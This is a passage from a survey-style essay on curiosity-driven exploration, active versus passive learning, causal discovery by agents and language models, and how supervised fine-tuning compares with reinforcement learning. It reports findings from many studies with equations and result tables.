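Mantiuk and colleagues compared an agent whose categories they fixed by hand with one that learned its own. Both explored a grid with walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice that made them slip at random. The first agent kept a table with an entry for each position and direction. The second was based on Dreamer, a program that learns a world model from images and assigns each situation to an internal state.

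The agent with the table had 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. When rewarded for information gain, it explored the most but often slid into lava because it kept trying to predict the ice. The empowerment reward kept it at its starting point, where its actions had reliable effects and it never died. With the two rewards added together, it explored most of the grid and had the best ratio of states discovered to deaths.

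Rewarding novelty failed with Dreamer in a way that couldn't happen with a fixed table. The agent earned reward for reaching internal states it had rarely been in, but its world model kept changing parts of those states as it learned. Familiar places therefore counted as new, and the agent earned reward without going anywhere. It had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents.

Information gain made the Dreamer agent fixate on walls that moved at random. The way Mantiuk and colleagues calculated it for Dreamer helps to explain this. They measured how far the internal state inferred after an observation differed from the one predicted before it. For the random pixel, the prediction is 50–50 and the observation reveals its value, so the reward is one bit in every frame, forever. In this case the measure behaves like prediction error, even though it is called information gain,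 which should fade.

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, also found that what a learner represents affects where it goes. Their agent predicts its own internal features of future images, and the prediction error both trains those features and serves as the curiosity reward. It did well on five of eight difficult tasks in simulated 3D rooms. Guo and colleagues also tested a version that predicted fixed random image features instead of learned ones. It still mastered a task that mainly required moving around, but it failed at tasks that required handling objects or using tools.

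These experiments show a loop in which features affect exploration and exploration supplies the data for new features. Small differences between two learners might grow in this loop until they had different concepts. That is a reason to expect curiosity to matter, but neither study tested whether this happens. Mantiuk and colleagues compare learning an internal state to forming a category, but they measured exploration and later reward, not which situations the agents grouped together. Guo and colleagues measured scores on games and tasks.

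### Curiosity and the recognition of rooms

Du, Gan and Isola (2021), in *Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence*, tested categories directly. Their agent moved through simulated houses for 10 million steps and trained a visual network on the images it saw. The network learned to give two altered copies of an image, such as differently cropped or coloured ones, similar representations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and to tell different images apart. The policy earned more when the two copies came out less alike:

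$$r=1-\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)$$

At first, the reward was the network's whole training error. The agent could earn a high reward by standing still, because it would see identical images, which no network can tell apart.

To test the network, Du and colleagues trained a linear readout to sort real photographs into 59 kinds of indoor scene. The readout was correct for 21.2% of photographs, compared with 9.2% for a network with random weights, so the curious agent had learned features that help to recognise types of room. A network trained passively on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by people, reached 54.6%. This comparison favours the passive network, because it had labels and was trained on real photographs.

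To see whether choosing data matters, the natural comparison is with the same visual network trained on images from an agent that moved at random. Du and colleagues report this comparison for a smaller experiment in a single house, but not for the main recognition test. In the smaller experiment, the correct scene type was among the readout's five best guesses 11.0% of the time with curious exploration, 9.5% with random movement and 9.0% with a novelty reward. Guessing would score $5/59=8.5\%$ if this experiment also used 59 scene types. The network with random weights scored 27.6% on the same measure in the main test, so none of the three networks seems to have learned much from one house.

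As part of a wider test of new tasks, Du and colleagues also froze the networks and used them to train new agents to find named kinds of object, which requires some grasp of categories. Agents with the curious agent's features succeeded 4.0% of the time on average, compared with 2.6% for features from the novelty-seeking agent and 1.1% for features from random movement. But the five runs behind the 4.0% average had success rates of 12%, 4%, 3%, 1% and 0%, and without the best run the average would be 2%. These runs also appear to have repeated only the navigation training, since Du and colleagues describe using one pretrained model throughout.

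The images did not differ much. A standard measure of visual variety was 0.708 for random movement, 0.717 for the novelty reward and 0.728 for the curious agent. This may partly explain why the networks differed little in what they learned.

### Curiosity about a robot's own movements

Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, report a clearer advantage on a different kind of test. Their system, DySCOVER, controls a simulated robot arm with a humanlike hand in front of a fixed camera. The robot changes what the camera sees by moving. One network compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. A world model predicts the next code from the current code and the action.

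DySCOVER's reward has two parts. The first is the error in reconstructing the new image. The second compares the world model's prediction error with the error that a slowly updated network expects in that situation:

$$\max\big(0,\ \log e-\log b\big)$$

where $e$ is the actual error and $b$ is the expected one. If a movement always produces an error of 0.2 and the system has learned to expect this, the reward is zero. An unexpected error of 0.4 earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Rewarding the raw error instead made the robot move more violently, since large movements are harder to predict.

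Zarifis and colleagues compared five ways of choosing movements, keeping the networks, training schedule and test images the same. After 10 million steps, they measured the average squared error in reconstructing 3,000 images of the robot in random positions:

| How the robot chose its movements | Reconstruction error ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.08 |
| Reconstruction error as reward | 3.24 |
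| Prediction error as reward | 3.12 |
| Both, with raw prediction error | 3.02 |
| Both, with adjusted prediction error (DySCOVER) | 2.77 |

Random movement produced an error 47.3% higher than DySCOVER's. Rewarding the robot for seeking images it reconstructed badly closed nearly two-thirds of that gap, and adding the adjusted prediction reward closed the rest. Zarifis and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds. The standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for the reconstruction reward and 4.1% for DySCOVER, so the 14.5% difference between them is unlikely to be chance. They give no standard deviation for random movement, but its gap from DySCOVER is much larger.

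They then added objects to the scene and continued training for a million steps. DySCOVER's robot moved objects by more than 5 centimetres 18% more often than the robot with only the reconstruction reward, and its error on the parts of the image that showed objects was 17% lower. Since DySCOVER began this stage with a better visual network, they also gave that network to a robot with only the reconstruction reward. That robot's error was still 5.2% higher than DySCOVER's, which suggests that the data DySCOVER collected in this stage also helped.

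### Reconstruction and categories

A lower reconstruction error means that the code preserves more of the image, but this says little about which categories the network has. The images in the DySCOVER experiment have $320\times320=102{,}400$ pixels. Suppose a cup's handle covers 50 of them, and a network leaves it out, with a squared error of 0.04 on each of those pixels. The average error for the whole image rises by

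$$\frac{50\times0.04}{102{,}400}\approx0.2\times10^{-4}$$

This is only about 7% of DySCOVER's total error. A network that drew the table slightly more accurately could leave out every handle and still score better than one that distinguished cups with and without handles.

Two networks can also reconstruct images equally well but organise them differently, as in the earlier example of towels and buckets. Zarifis and colleagues did not measure how well categories could be read out linearly from their network, or the similarity structure of its representations. Their experiment is good evidence that choosing by curiosity gave their network a more useful set of images, but it doesn't show that the network acquired different concepts.

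### Giving a curious agent's log to another network

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested whether another learner can learn as well from an active agent's log as the agent itself did. They trained Dreamer agents on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games, with three random seeds for each. They then trained two other agents on each log. One could sample from the whole log from the start, and the other received the original agent's batches in their original order. Both started from different random weights and collected no data.

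When the original agent collected data only by pursuing the task, both passive agents generally did worse than it. They made mistakes that the original agent didn't, and the log had no examples of how to recover from them.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues rewarded the original agent only for disagreement among its world models. The passive agent with the whole log then generally scored higher than the original agent, and the passive agent that received the batches in order usually scored about the same as the original. In the equation that separates control from data, the effect of control on task scores was about zero or negative.

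The design makes this less surprising. The curious agent used one policy to explore and another to learn the task only from the data the first collected, so all three agents learned the task from data that another policy had gathered. The curious agent differed only in that its data suited the gaps in its own world models. People learning categories seem to benefit from examples chosen to fit their own hypotheses, but these networks learned about equally well from data chosen to fit another network.

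Broad data was not always best. On two difficult tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object to a target, agents trained on data collected purely out of curiosity did much worse than an agent that had pursued the task. For the running robot, weighting curiosity and the task equally improved scores, especially for passive agents.

Chen and colleagues also measured the world models' errors, but they tested each agent along the path its own policy took. An agent that stays in familiar places can have a low error even with a poor world model, so these errors don't show whether the models learned the same things. Testing all the models on the same observations would be better, but the researchers would still need to examine the models' internal states to compare their concepts.

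A log may be less useful when the environment reacts to the observer. Kim and colleagues' fixed datasets leave out the sphere that hides when the agent looks at it, because its behaviour depends on where the observer looks. As with the coloured lamp, a passive learner could still learn from another agent's log how the sphere reacts, but only to the gaze movements recorded there.

None of these studies trained a network of the same design, but with different starting weights, on a curious agent's log and then compared the two networks' categories. Du and colleagues came closest by training a second kind of visual network on images their curious policy had gathered. It identified 14.8% of the indoor scenes correctly, compared with 21.2% for the curious agent's own network. But it also used a different learning rule, so the gap cannot be attributed to the agent's control over its observations.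 Researchers could remove that difference by training a fresh copy of the original network on the saved images, then use the same linear readout to test whether the copy recognised the scenes as well as the original did.

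## Acting and watching as sources of causal knowledge

A log of someone else's actions can mislead a learner if the person acting knew something that the log leaves out. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two closed boxes, and an expert with a tip about where it is opens the right box 90% of the time. Someone who watches many rounds but never hears the tip will correctly learn that the box the expert opens has a 90% chance of holding the prize. If the watcher then opens a box at random, the chance of finding the prize is 50%. But a watcher who treats their own choice as evidence of where the prize is, like the expert's choices, will still expect a 90% chance.

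Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that someone opens. The two probabilities are

$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)=0.9$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=0.5$$

They differ only in the last factor. The probability that the prize is in box 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when the expert opens that box, but stays at 0.5 when the watcher opens it at random. The symbol $do(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, marks an intervention. The expert's choice isn't an intervention, because it depends on where the prize is.

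The watcher could learn the right figure without opening any boxes, by reading a log of people who opened them at random and found a prize half the time. If the log instead mixed equal numbers of guessers and experts without labeling them, the figure would be 70%, which is wrong for both groups.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this puzzle to explain a fault in sequence models. These models, of which language models are the best known, learn to predict the next item in a record. Engineers can turn one into an agent by letting it take whatever action it predicts an expert would take. Each action is then added to the history the model uses to make its next prediction. Nothing in that history shows that the action was a guess, so the model predicts the outcome as if an informed expert had acted.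 The paper calls this *self-delusion*.

The error grows when the model acts repeatedly. In one of their examples, a player chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. The table shows what the model should conclude after it picks arm 3, and what it concludes if it treats its own pick as the expert's.

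| Chance that arm 3 is the best | Own pick treated as evidence | Own pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |

When the model treats its own pick as evidence, its confidence in arm 3 rises even if the arm gives no reward. In two of three sample runs, it settled on a wrong arm. In one of those, it chose that arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its picks as interventions, it was choosing the best arm almost every time by the end of all three runs.

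Ortega and colleagues propose training this behaviour through *counterfactual teaching*. The agent acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The agent becomes more likely to choose the expert's action, but it learns to make predictions from the results of its own actions. In the two-box game, the agent would find the prize half the time and learn to expect that rate.

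This method needs an expert on hand during training. If the agent opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show the result of the agent's action. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may be in a different place there. A larger collection of recordings has the same problem, since the hidden tip influenced all of them.

The delusion arises only when a hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the results. If the boxes are glass, for example, the model can see what the expert knew, and the two formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small in many practical cases, because the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

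### Retraining a model on its own actions

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found a remedy that doesn't need an expert during training. They trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five changed at random. The experts knew the full code and always succeeded, so the model learned to predict success after its own guesses too. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures. A measure of the gap between its predicted and actual chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. It found the code about as often as before, 17.1% of the time compared with 16.3%, because it couldn't learn the five random settings from its own games.

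The hidden factor can also be how well someone will play later. In a three-round card game, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, regardless of later play. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by playing diamonds in all three rounds, so always playing diamonds guarantees a win. But among people who play at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates these winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, as if someone else might spoil its later moves. If it then learns repeatedly from its own wins, this share rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining converges on the best strategy in games of this kind.

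Today's language models go through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and often includes training on the model's own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that post-trained models continue their own answers with more confidence than other models' answers to the same questions. One model showed almost none of this difference before post-training. In another, the difference appeared after a stage that used text the model hadn't written, so a model doesn't need to train on its own actions to recognise them. Recognising them may be necessary for avoiding self-delusion, but it isn't enough, because a model could recognise its own guess and still treat it as evidence.

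### Imitators that pick the wrong cause

Extra information can also lead an imitator to learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after it brakes. A network trained without the dashboard view learns to respond to the pedestrians. A model of people's preferences can pick out the wrong feature in a similar way.

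de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by showing the imitator the expert's previous action. In the video game Pong, this improved its predictions of the expert's moves in unseen recordings but lowered its score when it played. They also cite a driving simulation in which networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better but had about twice as many collisions. Testing an imitator on more recordings therefore doesn't reveal the problem, because the misleading connection is present in those too.

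De Haan and colleagues' solution was to train a single network on randomly chosen subsets of its inputs, so that it learned a different policy for each subset. With only a pedestrian and a dashboard light as inputs, there are four policies. The ones that use the light look good on the recordings, but a few test drives show that the policy using only the pedestrian is best. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so they estimated a score for each input instead of testing every subset.

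In simulations of a car climbing a hill and a one-legged robot hopping, tens of trial runs removed most of the harm from the extra input. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs on the hopping task. Asking an expert what to do where the policies disagreed also helped on these two tasks, but not on the video games. The method works less well when each input mixes several features of the scene, and de Haan and colleagues validated it only in fairly simple simulations.

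Experimenters can run these tests for an imitator that only watches. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) chose the starting state of each demonstration and then let the expert take over. In the driving example, they might place a pedestrian at a random spot. The driver's later braking would depend on the pedestrian's position, but the dashboard light at the start would not, since nobody had braked yet. Their method would therefore hide the light from the imitator. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides anything the expert responds to.

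### The case against passive learners

Some researchers have argued that a passive learner can't acquire causal concepts at all. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand that one thing causes another, a learner must be able to predict what would happen if someone intervened on the cause.
2. Worlds with different causes can produce exactly the same observations when nobody intervenes.
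3. A passive learner's training data contain only such observations.
4. The data therefore can't show the learner which of these worlds it is in.
5. So a passive learner can't acquire causal concepts.

The boxes illustrate the second premise. A mechanism could, 90% of the time, drop a prize into whichever box someone opens. A log of people opening these boxes would look the same as the log of the informed expert, but someone who opened a box at random would find the prize 90% of the time instead of 50%. Ortega and colleagues point out that the learner has to know whether the prize's location is set before or after the choice.

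Pearl argued in 2018 that a machine learning system can learn only associations if all it does is optimise some property of its observed data. Willig and colleagues applied the idea to language models, which they called "causal parrots" because, in their view, the models only repeat causal facts that people have written down.

The second premise has exceptions, since a learner can work out some special kinds of causal system from observations alone. The third premise is the weakest. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper are still results of interventions when someone else reads them. Much of the text on the internet describes people changing something and seeing what happened, as when a programmer looks for a bug.

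The conclusion also conflates two kinds of knowledge. A learner may not know what causes what in a new system but still know how to find out.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen and colleagues first made a formal argument that a passive learner can acquire such a method. Suppose an expert faces a different causal system in each recording. The expert first sets every variable in turn and observes the effects:

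$$do(X_1=x_1),\ do(X_2=x_2),\ \dots,\ do(X_n=x_n)$$

The expert then uses the results to choose actions that achieve a goal. The learner can easily imitate the first stage, because it follows a fixed routine. Running this routine on a new system gives the learner all the information it needs to work out the causes. If it has also learned a general way of using such results, it can in principle choose the right actions. This setup also satisfies Ortega and colleagues' condition for avoiding delusion, because the expert's final choice depends on results that the learner can see.

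The argument shows only that success is possible, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it happens in practice. They created systems with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, enough to set each variable once, and was then told which variable to maximize. During training it only imitated recordings of an expert, and D never affected E in those recordings, even indirectly. In the test, the agent chose its own actions, D strongly influenced E, and the goal was to increase E.

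The agent came close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler strategies. Two used correlations, one of which adjusted for the other variables. The third repeated whichever action had produced the highest value of the goal variable, and the fourth used the action that had changed that variable most, reversing the direction if necessary. The agent's choices matched the expert's best action significantly more often than they matched any of these strategies. It had therefore used a kind of causal link it had never seen in training.

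In a version with ten variables, a cue showed the agent which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when the cue marked a combination it had never seen.

The agent's performance on new systems depended heavily on the variety of the recordings. The main training set drew on 1,277 possible patterns of causal links. With 428 patterns the agent did worse, and with 195 it did poorly.

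Passive training had taught the agent how to experiment, but it still had to be able to intervene at test time to do well. Lampinen and colleagues also trained and tested agents that could only watch the variables change on their own before choosing an action. These agents did better than agents with no information about the system, but much worse than agents that could experiment.

Imitation doesn't always teach a general method. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents had to find out which objects switched on a machine. Agents trained by imitation learned the causal patterns in their training data but failed on new ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning did the same, though they had controlled their own actions during training.

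### What explanations add

Explanations can make passive learning easier. Lampinen and colleagues built a game that rewarded an agent for picking the object that was unique in the right feature, which might be colour, shape or texture. The agent could, for example, change an object's colour and then pick it up to see whether colour was the right feature. During training, the agent also had to predict written explanations, such as that an object was correct because its shape was unique. Agents learned the game less readily without this extra task.

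In another version, explanations determined which concept the agent learned. Every correct object in the recordings was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The agents had no control over the data, but the explanations let them tell these concepts apart as an experiment would have.

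Lampinen and colleagues also gave the game in written form to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They showed it four example games in which one feature was never the correct one. Chinchilla could then play games in which that feature was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Lampinen and colleagues note that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, that the agents had few possible actions, and that the recordings came from an expert who experimented well. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies. Hidden causes also remain a problem for passive learners in general.

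### People and language models testing a machine

People who know how to carry out an experiment may still choose a poor one. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked adults to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine needed two objects at once. Some people chose their own tests, and others watched a partner's tests and results. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of a partner's tests instead. The table shows how often people got the harder version right.

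| | Identified the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched a partner's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but saw a partner's results | 12% | 57% |

People who proposed tests without seeing the results did worst, so proposing tests didn't help by itself. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. But some people may have mistaken a partner's result for the result of their own proposal and drawn false conclusions, which could also explain some of the low scores.

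Samiei and colleagues gave six language models the same task, and each model chose its own tests. In the harder version, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 people, while the weakest model succeeded once. Since no model watched another's tests, these results don't show whether choosing the tests helped them.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that language models tend to choose tests that would confirm their current guess, and that models with less of this bias generally do better.

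### Harder tests of language-model agents

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out which variables affected which from small tables of numbers. On a measure of how many causal links the models got right, Sonnet scored 31.7% with a limited number of interventions and 36.1% when it could only observe. GPT-5.4 scored about 23% either way, no better than random guessing. A standard statistical method with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%. Deb and colleagues present these results as a calibration of the test, because random guesses score too well on it. Still, being able to intervene didn't help these models much.

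*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) investigated why models fail. It asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome, using meaningless variable names so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. A thermostat, for example, isn't a direct cause of a room's temperature, because it affects the temperature only through the heater. To discover this, an experimenter has to change the thermostat while keeping the heater fixed.

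When Liu and colleagues supplied results from controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it succeeded in 9. Across all models, 94.5% of errors came from gathering inadequate evidence. This breakdown may understate how often models misread evidence, since a model that never tests a variable has no evidence about it to misread.

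Giving the agent 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but it still ran almost no controlled experiments. Three models that never ran controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a written five-step procedure, and found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without instructions and succeeded every time.

Even GPT-6 Astra struggled with a less tidy problem. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models up to 15 experiments to repair a simulated system, such as a greenhouse with falling output. The system had about 25 controls with realistic names, but their effects were random, so models could not rely on ordinary knowledge of greenhouses. A model passed if its repair worked and it explained the cause correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, while several other models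 never or almost never passed.

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tested at least one relevant control on its own in 94% of cases, but tried a working repair in only half. It usually missed the right setting or a second control that the repair required. When models tried a working repair, they recommended it 95% of the time. A simple program that tested the controls most correlated with the outcome repaired about 51% of the systems, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra's 53%, but explained the cause poorly.

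The models had difficulty choosing experiments, but they were also limited by normally seeing only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% in an earlier run to 56%.

Engineers can also take the choice of experiment away from the language model. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the language model proposes possible mechanisms, and a statistical rule chooses the experiment that should best tell them apart.

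All these models learned from text, and most had probably also learned from their own actions. Their scores therefore show how well they choose experiments, but not whether they learned to do so from passive or active training.

### When the learner has to intervene itself

A learner can learn how to experiment from a log of other people's interventions, just as it can learn from a log what the coloured lamp's buttons do. If those people had private information, the log must also record that information or mark the actions that didn't depend on it.

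A learner that has to predict the results of its own actions needs data that meet a stricter condition: they must come from an actor that knows no more than the learner does. The learner's own runs meet this condition automatically, which is why they corrected the padlock model's false confidence. Runs by an identical copy would work just as well, so even here the learner doesn't need to control how the data are collected.

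A new system is different because existing records may not contain the result the learner needs. Someone then has to intervene on the system, but this could be an experimenter who passes on the results, as Liu and colleagues did for Sonnet. The learner has to intervene itself only when nobody else has run the right test. Passive training can prepare it to do this, but an agent that can choose any experiment may still choose one from which it learns little.

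## Learning from one's own mistakes

The padlock model stopped overrating its guesses once it trained on its own failed games. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much worse a learner does when another learner makes all the mistakes. They modelled their experiment on the kitten carousel, with two game-playing networks in place of the kittens.

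For every action $a$ available in a situation $s$, each network estimates a *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it would collect by taking that action and playing well afterwards. When it plays, it usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally takes a random one.

The active network plays Atari video games and stores its most recent million steps. Both networks train on the same batches of these steps, in the same order. They have the same design but different random starting weights, and the passive network plays only when the researchers test it. Unlike the riding kitten, the passive network receives the action that came before each image, and it cannot get bored. The main remaining differences are that only the active network chooses the data they both learn from and can correct its own mistakes through further play.

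Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play well from the same data its active partner learned from successfully. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and a wrong one often does no lasting harm. After 100 million steps, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. Two active networks with different starting weights might also disagree often, so the game scores are better evidence of the passive network's failure than the rate of disagreement.

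### Narrowing down the cause

One suspect was the way these networks compute their training targets. After each step, training moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the network. A network therefore learns partly from its own estimates, so an early error could grow. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network did overestimate some Q-values more and more as training went on.

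Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive network on the same targets that its partner computed and used. The passive network stopped overestimating relative to its partner, but the gap in scores shrank only a little, so bad targets made the problem worse but were not its main cause.

Changing the data had a larger effect. When the active network took more random actions, the passive network came closer to matching its score. The game also sometimes randomly repeated the previous command instead of carrying out the new one, but this made no substantial difference. Giving the passive network a larger store of past steps mostly delayed its decline. Extra training on the same data made it play worse, so its poor play was not simply due to too little training.

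The different starting weights were not the whole explanation either. In another experiment, the researchers trained one network until it played well and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the original's games. Although these games came from the copy's own starting policy, its scores fell quickly in all but the easiest games. This shows that passive training can destroy a skill the network already has, though it doesn't compare two learners, since the original had stopped learning.

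The same thing happened when the copy only had to predict the score the original went on to collect, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its predictions for the recorded games became accurate, but its own play collapsed.

Finally, the researchers let the second network play too and mixed its games into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data came from its own games and disappeared when half did.

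### Why the errors last

Suppose an agent can take ten actions in some situation. The best is worth 10 points and jumping is worth 2, but a network estimates jumping at 12. If this is the active network, it jumps the next time it reaches that situation and collects about 2 points, and training then lowers the estimate.

A passive network with the same error gets data that could correct it only when its partner jumps. If the partner already has a low estimate for jumping, it jumps only when it acts at random. With 1% random actions spread evenly over ten options, that happens about once in 1,000 visits. Meanwhile, the passive network keeps training on the other actions, and because one set of weights produces all its estimates, each of those updates can also shift the estimate for jumping. Ostrovski and colleagues think this spillover is central to the problem.

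At test time, the network takes whichever action has the highest estimate, so a single large overestimate among ten actions is enough to make it choose badly. The bad move may then lead to situations that its partner never reached, where its other estimates are unreliable too.

Acting corrects an agent's overestimates better than its underestimates. An active network that rates an excellent action too low will rarely take it, and may keep missing the reward unless it explores. This account may also explain why passive learners kept up with the curious Dreamer agents but not with the task-driven ones, since a curious agent tries many actions that a skilled player would avoid.

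### Features or estimates

A network that plays badly may lack the right concepts, or it may have them and attach the wrong values to its actions. The Atari network has five layers, and the last computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the fourth layer's features. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network some of its active partner's layers and trained only the rest. It played better the more of these layers it used, and it matched its partner when only its last layer was trained.

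This could mean that active learning produced better features, such as a clear distinction between a missile and the background. Ostrovski and colleagues favour the explanation that a single layer has too little freedom to produce wild estimates for rarely tried actions. If so, the passive network's features might have been just as good. Researchers could test this by freezing those features and letting an active agent train a new last layer on them. If the agent played well, the passive network's features contained the distinctions that the game required.

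Another experiment suggests that the problem lies in the estimates. Instead of learning from rewards, the passive network learned to reproduce all of its partner's Q-values for each recorded situation. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it entirely in some games. The copied Q-values cover actions that the active network rarely took, so they supply much of the information missing from the recorded rewards. In the games where the gap closed, the passive network could evidently learn the necessary distinctions from images that its partner had chosen. But the active network had also computed the Q-values, and some of its concepts may have reached the passive network through them.

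### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The Atari networks started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal from text before developers train it on a specific task. They mainly use two methods for this training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes this as off-policy learning even if an earlier model wrote the answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

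Both methods usually take their questions from a fixed set. Comparing them therefore tests own-error correction more than the choice of observations.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on two tasks and tested it under changed rules. One task was to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was to follow directions through a city, which used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The table shows success rates for the cards and the share of correct steps for navigation, all under the changed rules.

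| Task | Before this training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance modestly, while supervised fine-tuning made it much worse, especially in navigation. The two methods used equal computation but different data. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on an expert's correct answers, while reinforcement learning let it see its own attempts, get feedback on them and try again.

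Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on card-game records that included errors and feedback, and its performance under the changed rules still got worse. The lack of errors in the expert data is therefore a less likely cause of the decline. But the records were fixed, so they did not change with the mistakes the model was making at each stage of training.

Reinforcement learning had limits too. It started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Without this, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that it could learn nothing from.

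### A reply about the training data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the damage to using the same instructions in every training example. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After supervised fine-tuning with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model solved 98% of the training puzzles, but it solved none when the instructions gave the commands new names.

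Lin and colleagues then kept the new names in the instructions but scored the answers by the old ones, and the model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still solve them but was ignoring the new names. As with the imitator that braked for the dashboard light, the training data fit both the right rule and the wrong one, because "answer 'up'" and "answer with the word that the instructions give for up" had always produced the same output.

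Lin and colleagues remedied the problem by replacing the commands in each training example with random words and explaining those words in the instructions. The model then solved 84–92% of puzzles with unfamiliar command names, without needing to learn from its own attempts.

Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, but adding written reasoning to the answers did. On a larger grid with two boxes, the Qwen model solved 40% of the puzzles with both changes, compared with 19% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 10% after reinforcement learning. However, the reasoning came from another model that had learned the tasks through reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues had removed its wrong answers, so the supervised model was benefiting from the other model's trial and error.

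The reinforcement learning baseline was also rather weak. A Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of the original puzzles, compared with 99% when trained on the improved supervised data. On card games with five cards instead of four, the Llama model did better with reinforcement learning, scoring 37% compared with 23%.

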